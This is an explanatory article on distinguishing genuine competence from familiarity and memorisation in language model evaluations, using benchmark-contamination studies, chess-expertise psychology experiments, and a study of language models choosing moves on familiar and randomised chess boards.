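# Separating competence from familiarity in language model evaluations

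## What is the difference between competence and familiarity?

Competence is command of a procedure that carries over to new cases of a task. Familiarity is the help a solver gets from having seen the question, its pattern or the task's usual form before. A language model can answer a test question correctly through either. Developers and researchers want to know which it was because that affects how well they should expect the model to do on questions unlike those in the test. Psychologists faced a similar problem decades ago when they asked how much of a chess master's skill was memory for familiar positions.

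### What a language model learns from

A language model learns by guessing the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a passage. After each guess, the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely, and it repeats this over trillions of tokens. Most companies don't release the text they use, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, publishes everything for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens from web crawls, academic papers and similar sources. The model then trains on 100 billion tokens picked to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, followed by a batch of long documents. After that, it imitates worked examples, learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and practises on problems, many of which a program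 can mark right or wrong.

These last steps, called post-training, used to be short. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, write that post-training now uses up to hundreds of billions of tokens, about as many as the entire first stage of training for leading models four or five years earlier. They also describe how developers choose the material. When models do badly on a hard new test, developers collect or generate large numbers of similar exercises, and within a year or so the scores are close to the maximum.

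### What an accuracy figure leaves open

A benchmark is a test made up of a fixed set of questions, called items, with known answers, which researchers use to score models. Hardt (2025) gives the classical recipe in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which is to split a body of data in two, let model builders do anything they like with the training part, and rank the models on the test part. The two parts must stay separate, which is hard to guarantee with language models because benchmark items are on public web pages, often beside their answers, and a web crawl can collect them. The presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data is called contamination.

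Evaluations usually report a single number, accuracy, which is the share of items that the model answered correctly. Let *f* be the share of items that a model can answer from memory, and *c* its accuracy on the rest. Its score is then *f* + (1 − *f*)*c*. A model with no memorised items and *c* = 0.8 scores 80%. A model that has memorised 60% of the items and gets half of the rest right also scores 80%, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. On fresh items of equal difficulty, the first model would still score 80%, but the second would score 50%. The formula is crude, because memory is rarely all or nothing, but it shows a real problem, which is that accuracy alone can't determine both *f* and *c*.

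Researchers get a second equation by comparing accuracy on the original items with accuracy on variants, which are altered versions of those items. The drop is accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the variants, in percentage points. In the example, it would be 0 for one model and 30 for the other. How to interpret a drop depends on which of three depths of familiarity the alteration removes.

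### Familiarity with the item, the template and the usual rules

The shallowest kind of familiarity is with the exact item. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for it by giving models the first 60% of the text of each of the 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 benchmark and having them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics, reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly, without being given the rest of the question. For Llama3.1-8B, a general model of similar size from another developer, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newly released set of problems, the Qwen model completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly. Mathematical skill alone seems unlikely to produce that pattern.

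Larger models do this too. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bugs from open-source software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original human fix or verbatim details of the problem for some tasks.

Deleting every exact copy would still leave familiarity with the template, the pattern that a family of items shares once one strips out the names and numbers. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, went looking for what they call semantic duplicates: training examples with different wording from a test item but the same logical core, so that learning to solve the one suffices for the other. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, whose makers had already filtered it against benchmarks. Every problem in MBPP, a set of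 short programming exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate there, and so did 76% of the contest problems in a second benchmark, CodeForces. No single standard filter would have removed more than about 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. (Exact copies had slipped through as well. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, was in the data verbatim, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed.)

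Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 further on rewritten duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy on that half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the other half, for which the model had received no duplicates. Accuracy on a separate benchmark of detective stories did not change. This suggests that the training helped with new items only if they were similar to the ones the model had trained on. However, they acknowledge that the model was near chance on the detective stories to begin with, so a modest real improvement might not have shown. In their programming experiment, training on duplicates of one benchmark also raised accuracy on another, from 55% to 67%.

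Template familiarity differs from competence by degree, and an experiment by Hassid and colleagues shows how hard the two can be to separate. They skipped the general first stage of training and trained models from scratch on about 3.2 million mathematics questions with worked answers. One such model, with 7 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), scored 43% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, even though the makers of the training set had removed questions that closely resembled benchmark problems. The three researchers conclude that post-training mainly fits a model to the type of problem in the test. One could equally say that a model has learned some mathematics if it can solve unseen competition problems after millions of exercises. Which description is better depends on how well the procedure the model learned works beyond competition problems, which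 the competition score doesn't measure.

The deepest kind is familiarity with a task under its usual rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a task as a function *f*<sub>w</sub> that turns an input into an output under a "world" *w*, the conditions under which the task is done. The default world is the set of conditions behind most examples of the task in text, such as base 10 for arithmetic, or counting list positions from 0 for the programming language Python. A model may have learned *f* for any world that a prompt specifies, or only for the default world. A test that uses only the default world can't separate the two, even if every item is new. A counterfactual task can, because it sets a familiar task under unusual rules, such as addition in base 9. In slides for a talk on this work, Wu, Qiu and colleagues call this problem "task variant overfitting"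 and distinguish it from "instance memorization", which new test items do address.

### Competence as a procedure that carries over

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use addition to explain competence. A system that stores a giant table of memorised sums is not competent at addition, because it has no way to work out a sum that isn't in the table. A system that has learned a general algorithm is competent, even if no human being adds that way. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a program could store the sum of each and score 100% on any test of two-digit addition, but it would fail as soon as it had to add three-digit numbers. Competence is a matter of degree, because a procedure that works for two-digit numbers may also work for three-digit numbers but fail for twenty-digit ones.

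Cognitive scientists since Noam Chomsky have also separated competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake but still knows how to conjugate the verb. This distinction leads to the rule in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that a single pass or fail does not prove that a system has or lacks a capacity.

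### One problem under five changes

Here is an invented word problem. *Lena's bakery sells 12 loaves every day. How many loaves does it sell in 3 weeks?* The answer is 12 × 7 × 3 = 252. Suppose the problem has circulated for years, on worksheets and in a benchmark, so that it appears with its answer all over the web. A tester can alter the problem in five ways.

Changing the wording or names in the problem about loaves changes its surface. For example, Omar's kiosk sells 12 newspapers each day, and the task is to find how many it sells in 3 weeks. Another option is to keep the sentences and change only the numbers, for example to 15 loaves and 4 weeks.

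Substituting meaningless words takes more care, because the new problem has to include any facts the original left unstated. For example: *Lena's florp emits 12 wugs every dax. A zib is 7 daxes. How many wugs does it emit in 3 zibs?* The original didn't need the middle sentence because people already know that a week has 7 days. Without that sentence, the new problem would be impossible to solve rather than just unfamiliar.

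To change the rules, the tester adds a sentence before the problem, such as *Suppose that a week has 5 days*, and the answer becomes 180. The remaining change is a small edit that makes the well-known answer wrong. If "every day" is replaced with "every week", the answer becomes 36 loaves. This version is easier than the original and looks almost identical to it.

A logically equivalent change keeps every relation the answer depends on, so the same reasoning gives the same answer or a translated one, such as "252 wugs" for "252 loaves". New wording and meaningless words both qualify if the tester writes them carefully. New numbers don't qualify because, although they keep the method, they change the quantities, and with them the answer and sometimes the difficulty (1,387 loaves a day would make the multiplication harder). Changed rules also keep the general method, loaves per day times days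 per week times weeks, but replace a value that the original didn't have to state. The one-word edit changes the relation itself, since days drop out of the problem.

A solver that relies only on competence should do as well on an equivalent variant as on the original, so a drop in score suggests familiarity with the original or a side effect of the rewriting. If the variant is not equivalent, the tester must also show that it is no harder than the original before drawing that conclusion.

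The table shows what two imaginary solvers would do. The purely competent solver has the procedure but no memory of the problem. The purely familiar solver has stored either the item with its answer or the template "multiply the two numbers, then multiply by 7", but has no procedure it could adapt.

| Change | Logically equivalent? | Right answer | Purely competent solver | Purely familiar solver |
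|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording or names | Yes | 252 | 252 | 252 if the new text still matches what it has stored; otherwise a guess |
| New numbers (15 loaves, 4 weeks) | No | 420 | 420 | 252 from the stored item; 420 from the stored template |
| Meaningless words | Yes | 252 | 252 | Probably a guess, since little is left to match |
| Changed rules (5-day week) | No | 180 | 180 | 252 |
| Small edit ("every week") | No | 36 | 36 | 252 |

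A model that succeeds with new numbers isn't simply recalling the item, but its success is no evidence against a stored template. Unlike the other changes, the changed rules and the small edit make a solver that relies on familiarity go wrong in a predictable way. An answer of 252 to the five-day-week problem therefore reveals more about a model's method than an answer of 174, though both lose the same mark. Even answering every version correctly doesn't quite prove competence. The model may have seen the five-day-week problem in training too, and Wu, Qiu and colleagues concede that they could never be certain how rarely a model had met their unusual conditions there.

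### Why real solvers do both

Most adults recall that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to work out 7 × 18. Recalling an answer isn't a fault in a person or a model. Spiesberger and colleagues take seriously the view that developers could include every common task in the training data, in which case shallow generalisation might serve most users well. Training pushes the model towards the right output however the model produces it, and recall and calculation both produce the right answer to a common question.

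Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, observed a mixture of competence and familiarity. They tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. From a set of school word problems in 11 languages, they kept only those that a model got right at least once in ten attempts without written reasoning, because recall is most suspect in these cases. Then they applied two of the five changes. When they altered one number in the English problems, their largest model still gave the old answer to 32% of them without written reasoning and to 20% with it. When they paraphrased the problems, a change they describe as logically equivalent, the same model got 81% right without written reasoning and 99% with it.

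A solver relying only on memory of the item would have kept giving the old answer to the altered problems, and a purely competent one would almost never have given it. The model fell between these two. The 32% and 20% figures are upper limits on memorisation, because about a tenth of the edits left the correct answer unchanged. Recall still seems to have played some part, though a smaller one when the model could write out its working.

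Researchers who look inside networks have found memorised answers and a general method in the same network. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments on small networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Such a network can form a circuit that carries out a general method while it still holds answers it memorised earlier. Until a later phase of training removes those answers, they cause errors on new sums even though the network already has the method.

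## How did psychologists separate chess skill from memory for familiar positions?

Competence and familiarity are also hard to separate in chess masters, who have played and studied thousands of games. A strong move may come from calculation, memory or both. Chess suits research on this problem because its players have ratings. The Elo system adjusts a player's rating after each competitive game, depending on the result and the opponent's rating. Barr (2024), in *An Analysis of Expertise-Induced Amnesia*, notes that a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win by about three to one. Because ratings depend on results, they measure skill at the game itself, and researchers can check which other abilities rise with them.

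### Five seconds at the board

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how masters and weaker players choose a move. He found no large differences in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked, but the masters considered better moves. He also gave players about five seconds to look at a position from a game they didn't know, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters and grandmasters (the highest title in chess) typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares. Players below master level did much worse.

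This could simply mean that masters have unusually good memories. Chase and Simon (1973) tested this in *Perception in Chess* by repeating the task with a control. They took positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, and made random positions by putting the same pieces on random squares. A player with a better general memory should remember both kinds better. Only three people took part: a master, a strong club player and a beginner.

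After looking at a real position for five seconds, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. With random positions, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real ones.

The master recalled 16 pieces, well short of the 23 or 24 that de Groot had reported. Chase and Simon blamed their choice of positions. Some came from weaker players' games or from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the master complained that some looked "unreasonable". When they tried nine calmer positions from a book of puzzles based on master games, the master's recall rose from 62% to 81%, but the beginner's also rose, from 18% to 33%. The new positions may therefore have been easier for everyone and not just more familiar to a master.

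The master recognised which games four of those nine positions came from, always within a second. Recall was 83% for these four and 79% for the other five. This is very little evidence, from one player and nine positions, but it suggests that having seen the exact position before hardly helped. The master's advantage seems to have come from something that many positions share.

### Chunks and templates

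Chase and Simon proposed that masters remember positions as chunks, which are familiar groups of elements that an expert recognises and stores as one unit, much as a reader takes in a whole word rather than its letters. Short-term memory has room for only a few units, in masters as in everyone else. If a master can remember 20 pieces but has space for about five chunks, each chunk must contain about four pieces. A beginner knows few chunks and runs out of space much sooner. Random positions contain few familiar groups, so a master can use few chunks to remember them.

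Chase and Simon measured pauses to find out where one chunk ended and the next began. In a companion task, players copied a position that stayed in view, and a video recording showed when they glanced back at it. They seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces placed after the same glance. Chase and Simon therefore treated a longer pause in the memory task as the boundary between two chunks.

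According to this theory, good recall is a by-product of learning to play. Chunks, or familiar patterns, help a player mainly by bringing plausible moves to mind. The player imagines the position after such a move, recognises further patterns in it, and continues from there. This would explain how de Groot's masters could examine no more moves than weaker players and still choose better ones.

Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, describe two weaknesses that later experiments exposed in the original theory. Players store positions in long-term memory faster than the theory allowed, and the theory did not connect small groups of pieces with the larger ideas that players use, such as the type of opening. Gobet and Simon addressed both problems with template theory, which proposes that frequently encountered chunks grow into templates. Like a template for a school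 word problem, each has a fixed core, in this case about a dozen pieces, and some slots that the player can quickly fill with details of the position at hand.

### Removing familiarity without removing meaning

Scrambling the board removes familiar patterns, but it also removes the attacks, defences and plans that make a position meaningful. Poor recall of random positions could result from either loss.

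The psychologist Pertti Saariluoma kept the local patterns of real positions but removed the overall plan by combining quarters from four different games, leaving each quarter in its usual part of the board. Players recalled these hybrids about as well as real positions. When he instead swapped two quarters of a single position, players recalled the moved quarters very badly. Recall seems to depend on local patterns in their usual places more than on whether the whole position makes sense.

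Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, did the reverse, changing the squares the pieces stood on while keeping the relations between them. They wanted to settle a dispute about how general a master's chunks are. The psychologist Dennis Holding had suggested that a chunk might record only a relation, such as a pawn defending a bishop, anywhere on the board. Each chunk would then apply to many positions, and masters would need far fewer than the 50,000 or so that Simon and his colleagues had estimated.

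Reflecting a position left to right separates the two possibilities. White's king often stands near the right-hand corner behind three pawns. The reflection moves the king and pawns to the left, where players see that arrangement less often, but it preserves every attack and defence. The rules of chess treat left and right alike except in castling, a special move of king and rook, and few of the positions still allowed it. The reflected position is therefore logically equivalent to the original, with the same value and a best move that mirrors the original's.

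Gobet and Simon showed 25 players four kinds of position for five seconds each: unchanged, with the colours swapped, reflected from left to right, and with both changes. Swapping the colours alone made no reliable difference, so they pooled the colour-swapped positions with the unchanged ones, and pooled the two reflected kinds together. "Experts" in the table are players just below master level.

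| Group | Recall without left-right reflection | Recall with left-right reflection | Loss in points | Loss as a share of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 masters | 77.3% | 62.9% | 14.4 | 19% |
| 11 experts | 49.7% | 38.6% | 11.1 | 22% |
| 9 strong club players | 34.5% | 27.5% | 7.0 | 20% |

Every group's recall fell by about a fifth, although no player reported noticing the changes Gobet and Simon had made to the positions. Holding's suggestion, at least in its extreme form, predicts no loss. A computer model of chess memory that stored every pattern together with its squares lost about as much as the human players did, an average of 11.4 points against their 10.3.

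Still, masters recalled the reflected positions better than experts recalled the ordinary ones. Much of the masters' knowledge still applied to the reflected positions. Gobet and Simon point out that small location-specific patterns might serve as cues to more general knowledge, such as when to attack the king, and that testing this would require a task other than recall. Lane and Chang argue in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience* that such knowledge plays a larger role, and that stronger players remember positions better partly because they understand chess concepts better.

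### What remains after scrambling

Chase and Simon's study of three players was too small to establish the rule that textbooks drew from it, that experts lose their advantage when the material is random. A small advantage would be easy to miss, and chunking theory itself gives a reason to expect one, because a scrambled board will contain a few familiar patterns by chance and a master knows more patterns.

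*Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for three to ten seconds. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would have a probability of 0.0017. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, in which the master recalled about two pieces and the beginner about three. The advantage was small, however, with players rated 400 points higher recalling about one more piece from a random position, compared with about five more from a position from a real game.

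Experts also recall random material better than less skilled people in fields outside chess. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined 28 samples with 903 participants, who recalled shuffled chess positions, shuffled lines of computer programs, random notes and similar material. The average correlation (*r*) between expertise and recall was .41, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that one rises in exact proportion to the other. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this publication bias lowered the correlation to .29. That is still clearly above zero, but it means expertise accounts for only about 8% of the variation in recall (.29 squared).

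The correlation was .42 for games, .36 for programming and .69 for music, while the results for sport and for a mixed group of other fields were too uncertain to exclude zero. Sala and Gobet suspect that the correlation was higher for music because the tasks were less random. In several of them, musicians had to recall five notes, each in one of nine places, whereas a chess player faces some 25 pieces on 64 squares. The amount of disruption in "random" material can therefore vary considerably between tasks.

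Gobet and Waters varied how much familiar structure the positions kept within one experiment. Ordinary random positions keep the pieces of a real game, so a master who knows which pieces usually remain after 20 moves could still benefit. To remove this advantage, they also chose the pieces at random, which produced boards with, for example, three black knights and no white king. In two intermediate conditions, they randomised a third or two-thirds of the pieces. Thirty-six players, from weak club players to grandmasters, saw each position for five seconds.

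| Group | Real positions | Same pieces on random squares | Random pieces on random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 83.7% | 18.3% | 14.8% |
| Masters and experts | 61.3% | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| Average to strong club players | 55.1% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Weak club players | 40.1% | 12.3% | 12.0% |

Even on the fully random boards, recall rose slightly with skill (*r* = .34). Gobet and Waters considered several other explanations. Better players did not score higher on a separate visual memory test, handle the mouse better or report trying harder. They also did not place noticeably more wrong pieces, as they would have if they had guessed more. The small remaining advantage probably comes from chess knowledge, although the grandmasters did slightly worse than the group below them.

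### When recall and move choice come apart

All these experiments measure memory, but a chess player's main task is to find good moves. If masters were good only because they recognised familiar positions, they should also lose most of their advantage in choosing moves on a random board. If they also had a general method, such as looking ahead and judging the results, they should keep much of that advantage.

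Holding and Reynolds (1982), in *Recall or evaluation of chess positions as determinants of chess skill*, tested memory and move choice on the same scrambled positions. Their 24 players, from novices to experts, saw each position for eight seconds and tried to recall it. They also had to choose the best move. Recall did not correlate with skill, but success in finding the best move did. This is the most direct evidence in the chess literature that stronger players can keep their advantage in unfamiliar positions.

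The study had only 24 players. In a sample that small, a correlation must reach about .40 to differ reliably from zero, so the study could easily have missed a recall advantage as modest as the one Sala and Gobet later found.

Players in Holding and Reynolds's study also had eight seconds to memorise a position but much longer to choose a move. When Gobet and Simon showed players random boards for between one and 60 seconds, the gap in recall between strong and weak players grew with the time available. Recall might have followed rating more closely in Holding and Reynolds's study too if players had been given as long to memorise a position as to choose a move.

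Holding used the result to argue that chess skill depends more on search, evaluation and general knowledge than on stored patterns. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, raised two objections. The first was that the positions were not completely random, since Holding and Reynolds had constructed them under some constraints, and the distribution of white and black pieces differed from chance. The second was that chunking theory had never limited pattern recognition to the position on the board. Players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine when looking ahead, so a memory test on the starting position leaves out much of the process.

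The second objection is a fair reading of Chase and Simon, but it makes the theory harder to test. After one or two moves, most pieces in a scrambled position are still on the same odd squares, so large familiar groups should still be rare. Small patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, can appear anywhere. If these patterns are what help strong players on random boards, then they are knowledge that carries over to new positions, and so are part of competence rather than an alternative to it.

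The two sides also disagree less than they once did. Gobet and Simon accepted Holding's criticisms that the original theory made chunks too small and had players store positions too slowly. Gobet repeated de Groot's study of how players choose moves and found that masters differed from weak players in more ways than de Groot had reported. Some of these differences supported theories of search, and others supported theories of pattern recognition.

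A modern chess engine can score moves on random boards far more precisely than human judges can. Barr used one in a master's thesis at Massey University in New Zealand, though mainly to study how well players remember their own thinking. Five players rated above 1900 and five rated below 1400 each had four minutes to choose a move in each of four random positions. Barr then evaluated the moves with Stockfish, an engine much stronger than any human player. The skilled group chose one of the engine's recommended moves 5 times out of 20, and the weaker group did so twice. On ordinary positions with the same time limit, two other groups of five scored 6 and 3 out of 20. The gap between skilled and weaker players was three moves on both kinds of board, but with so few moves it could easily be luck.

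Barr's average scores were closer, at 0.46 for the skilled players and 0.37 for the weaker ones, measured roughly in pawns of advantage. More than nine-tenths of the weaker group's average came from a single move worth 6.9 pawns. Without that position, the averages would be about 0.61 and 0.04. This is partly a flaw in the scoring, which credited players with the advantage they held after a good move, not with how much better the move was than the alternatives. Measuring how far each move fell short of the best available one would have kept a lopsided position from dominating the result.

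### What a familiar opening is worth

Random boards are an extreme case, and strong players often meet positions that are legal and sensible but outside their experience. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009) studied this in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, using expert players of similar general skill who specialised in different openings. Each player recalled positions and solved problems from their own opening and from one they didn't play, so positions familiar to one group were unfamiliar to the other.

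Players did better in both tasks with positions from their speciality, performing at about the level of players one standard deviation above them in general skill. That is roughly the difference between a master and a grandmaster. They also examined fewer moves in familiar positions, and followed them further ahead, than in unfamiliar ones.

This evidence limits what one can conclude from Holding and Reynolds. Strong players keep an advantage over weak ones on unfamiliar boards, but they play worse there than on familiar boards. Bilalić and colleagues go further and doubt that general problem-solving strategies are worth teaching to future experts, but their results don't require so strong a conclusion. A player who does worse outside a favourite opening still plays at an expert level that no beginner could reach by trying harder. Familiarity can also do harm. *Inflexibility of experts—reality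 or myth?* reports that some masters missed the best solution to a problem because a well-known one came to mind first (the Einstellung effect).

### Lessons for test design

A test should measure both the skill itself and memory for the material, because neither measurement can replace the other. Holding and Reynolds scored players' moves and reached a very different conclusion from the one psychologists might have drawn from Chase and Simon's random positions alone. Those positions could have led them to conclude that a master is no better than a beginner once the familiar patterns are gone. Asking a language model to complete a benchmark item from memory is similar to a recall test, while its answers to altered items show what it can do. Researchers have since tested language models' chess skill more directly by asking them to play from unfamiliar positions.

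Comparing solvers at several skill levels guards against mistaking a large drop in score for a lack of competence. Between real and fully random positions, Gobet and Waters's grandmasters fell by 68.9 percentage points and their weakest players by 28.1, so ranking players by the size of the drop would put the grandmasters last. They fell furthest because they started with the highest scores and everyone ended up near the bottom of the scale, where scores have little room to differ. Comparing proportional drops sometimes helps. In the mirror-image experiment, masters lost twice as many points as club players but about the same share of their recall. It is safer to report scores on both versions along with the drop, and to choose variants on which a competent solver can still do well.

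The amount of disruption matters too, and its effects can be hard to predict. When Gobet and Waters randomised only a third of the pieces, the grandmasters' recall fell from 83.7% to 28.1%, whereas their computer model had predicted 53%. Some players said they had concentrated on a small part of the board in all the positions that didn't come from games, which may have stopped them from using the familiar patterns that remained. A test with only an original and one heavily altered version would miss such effects. Using several kinds of change also helps, because each can remove something different. Mirror images remove familiar locations but keep the relations between pieces, while Saariluoma's hybrids keep local patterns but lose the overall plan.

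Finally, testers should expect even real experts to do somewhat worse on unfamiliar material. Masters recalled about a fifth less after a change that didn't affect the value of the position, and specialists solved problems less well outside their own openings. A drop in a language model's score is therefore weak evidence that the model has no competence, unless the drop is larger than competent people show on the same variants. The chess results can't tell testers how large a drop to expect, because most of the experiments measured five-second recall, which may be far more sensitive to familiarity than slower problem solving.

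## Do language models play unfamiliar chess positions as well as familiar ones?

Holding and Reynolds asked chess players to find good moves on scrambled boards. Researchers can give a language model the same task and score its moves with a chess engine. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) did this with five models and 1,500 positions in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. They couldn't inspect the models' training data, so they used a public database of more than 2.7 million master games since 1952 to estimate which positions had probably appeared in it.

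### Three classes of position

The 500 common positions each appear at least 1,000 times in the database. Pleiss and colleagues found them by starting from the initial position and following every continuation that was popular enough, so they all come from well-known openings.

To create the 500 random-move positions, the researchers had a program play ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position, then discarded any position that was in the database. These positions are new, but nearly all the pieces are still on the board and general advice about openings still applies.

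For the 500 random boards, the program put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. It picked pawns less often than their share of a real chess set would suggest, and gave each side at most eight pawns and one queen. The researchers rejected illegal boards and boards where the game was already over.

Each model received the position as a FEN string, a line of letters and digits that lists the pieces row by row, and had to return its best move with a short justification. The chess engine Stockfish then evaluated the position before and after the move. The difference is the centipawn loss, where a centipawn is a hundredth of the value of a pawn:

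loss = min(max(0, *e*<sub>before</sub> − *e*<sub>after</sub>), 1000)

A loss below 10 means the move was about as good as the engine's own choice, and a loss well above 100 is a blunder. Pleiss and colleagues gave an illegal move a loss of 1,000, the same as walking into checkmate, because an illegal move loses the game under the rules they applied. They also counted an answer as illegal if they couldn't extract a move from it.

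### Results by model

Each cell in the table gives the share of illegal moves, followed by the average centipawn loss with illegal moves included.

| Model and setting | Common positions | Random-move positions | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8%; 648 | 82.4%; 893 | 95.8%; 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4%; 175 | 28.0%; 514 | 67.6%; 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0%; 56 | 21.0%; 441 | 65.0%; 838 |
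| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0%; 9 | 0%; 70 | 12.4%; 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2%; 14 | 8.2%; 207 | 51.6%; 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2.2%; 35 | 17.0%; 434 | 72.0%; 830 |

The models gave every move in two notations. The GPT rows show results for square coordinates (such as e2e4) and the last two rows show results for standard chess notation, so small differences between the rows mean little.

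Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. The average loss includes a penalty for illegal moves, though, so it overstates how badly the models chose moves. Gemini lost an average of 729 centipawns on random boards, 516 of which came from that penalty. Its legal moves there lost about 439 on average, compared with about 12 on common positions.

Pleiss and colleagues also measured a player that picks legal moves at random. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's legal moves lost about a quarter as much as random moves on common positions, but were no better than random moves on random boards.

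At minimal reasoning, GPT-5's average loss was 70% lower than GPT-4o's on common positions but only 6% lower on random boards. Pleiss and colleagues interpret this as a sign of diminishing returns on unfamiliar material. However, this comparison makes little use of GPT-5's adjustable reasoning, which GPT-4o lacked. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's loss on random boards was 66% lower than GPT-4o's.

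### Illegal moves and the king in check

Pleiss and colleagues give more weight to illegal moves than to centipawn loss, because good moves may be harder for anyone to find on a random board. The rules are the same on every board, and checking a move against them takes a limited number of steps and no judgement. A player who knows the rules might need longer on a strange board but shouldn't break them more often. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which experts and novices looked for checks. Unfamiliar letters in place of the usual piece symbols slowed both groups down, but their error rates stayed below 1%.

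This is a good argument, but the random boards also made the rules harder to follow, because the player to move was often in check, meaning their king was under attack. A player in check may only make moves that end the attack. The player to move was in check on 54% of the random boards, compared with 0.4% of the common positions and 3.4% of the random-move positions. Boards with a player in check account for 57% to 97% of each model's illegal moves on random boards. In one example, White had to move the king out of check, but GPT-3.5 promoted a pawn and GPT-5 at minimal reasoning made a capture with a knight.

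With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves on 21.9% of the random boards where it was in check. Based on the totals, the rate on the other random boards was about 0.9%, or roughly two illegal moves on 230 boards. At that setting, the model almost always followed the rules on random boards when it was not in check, but when it was, it often overlooked the check or failed to answer it.

Unfamiliarity still seems to matter. In positions without checks, every model made more illegal moves on random boards than on random-move positions (51.7% versus 32.7% for GPT-4o). GPT-5 with moderate reasoning also made no illegal moves in the 17 random-move positions where it was in check. If its error rate there had been 21.9%, it would have had about a 1.5% chance of making none.

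A token limit inflated one of the worst figures, Claude's 72.0% rate of illegal moves on random boards. Pleiss and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of Claude's 500 answers on these boards hit the limit because Claude reasoned at length instead of giving the short answer they had asked for. Excluding the cut-off answers lowers the rate to 54.3%. The limit's true effect is uncertain because Claude may have written most about the hardest boards.

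An illegal move can also come from misreading the position. A model has to work out from the FEN string where each piece stands, and strings for random boards look different from those in published games. Asking each model whether its king was in check would have helped to separate misreading from bad move choice. The benchmark *Chess-World-Model* (2026), built from ten million games, tests knowledge of the board on its own by scoring whether a model can give the exact board after a sequence of moves. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) reviewed 84 studies of chess reasoning published since 2023. Of the 28 on language models, 18 measured legality or knowledge of the board, and only 13 tested generalisation, memorisation or robustness.

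### Does reasoning amplify memory?

Reasoning made GPT-5 much better in every class of position, yet Pleiss and colleagues conclude that it mainly amplifies memorisation. They base this on relative gains, which were smallest on random boards. The table gives their figures for the change from minimal to moderate reasoning. The second and last columns are calculated from those figures.

| Class | Fall in average loss, centipawns | Fall as a share of the loss | Tokens per position | Fall per 1,000 tokens | Fall per 1,000 tokens if play were perfect |
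|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common positions | about 40 | 77% | 3,426 | 22.5% | 29.2% |
| Random-move positions | about 420 | 85% | 11,800 | 7.2% | 8.5% |
| Random boards | about 550 | 65% | 16,953 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Reasoning gave the largest relative gain on random-move positions, none of which are in the database, and the largest absolute gain on random boards. If reasoning mainly amplified memory, it should have helped most with the positions a model has memorised.

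The figures per 1,000 tokens are less informative than they look. Pleiss and colleagues divided the percentage fall in loss by the number of tokens GPT-5 used. Because a loss can't fall by more than 100%, even perfect play on random boards would have scored only 5.9%, far below the 22.5% for common positions. The measure mostly reflects that GPT-5 wrote about five times as much on random boards, where a person would presumably also think for longer.

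GPT-5's loss on random boards was about 16 times its loss on common positions with minimal reasoning, and about 25 times with more reasoning. This ratio can grow even when play improves on every class of position, because it depends heavily on how small the loss on common positions is. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself, never made an illegal move with two seconds per position, and its average loss in the three classes ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns. If those extremes belong to the common positions and the random boards, as seems likely, its ratio is almost 14, close to that of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, even though it lost only about half a pawn on random boards, compared with more than eight for GPT-5.

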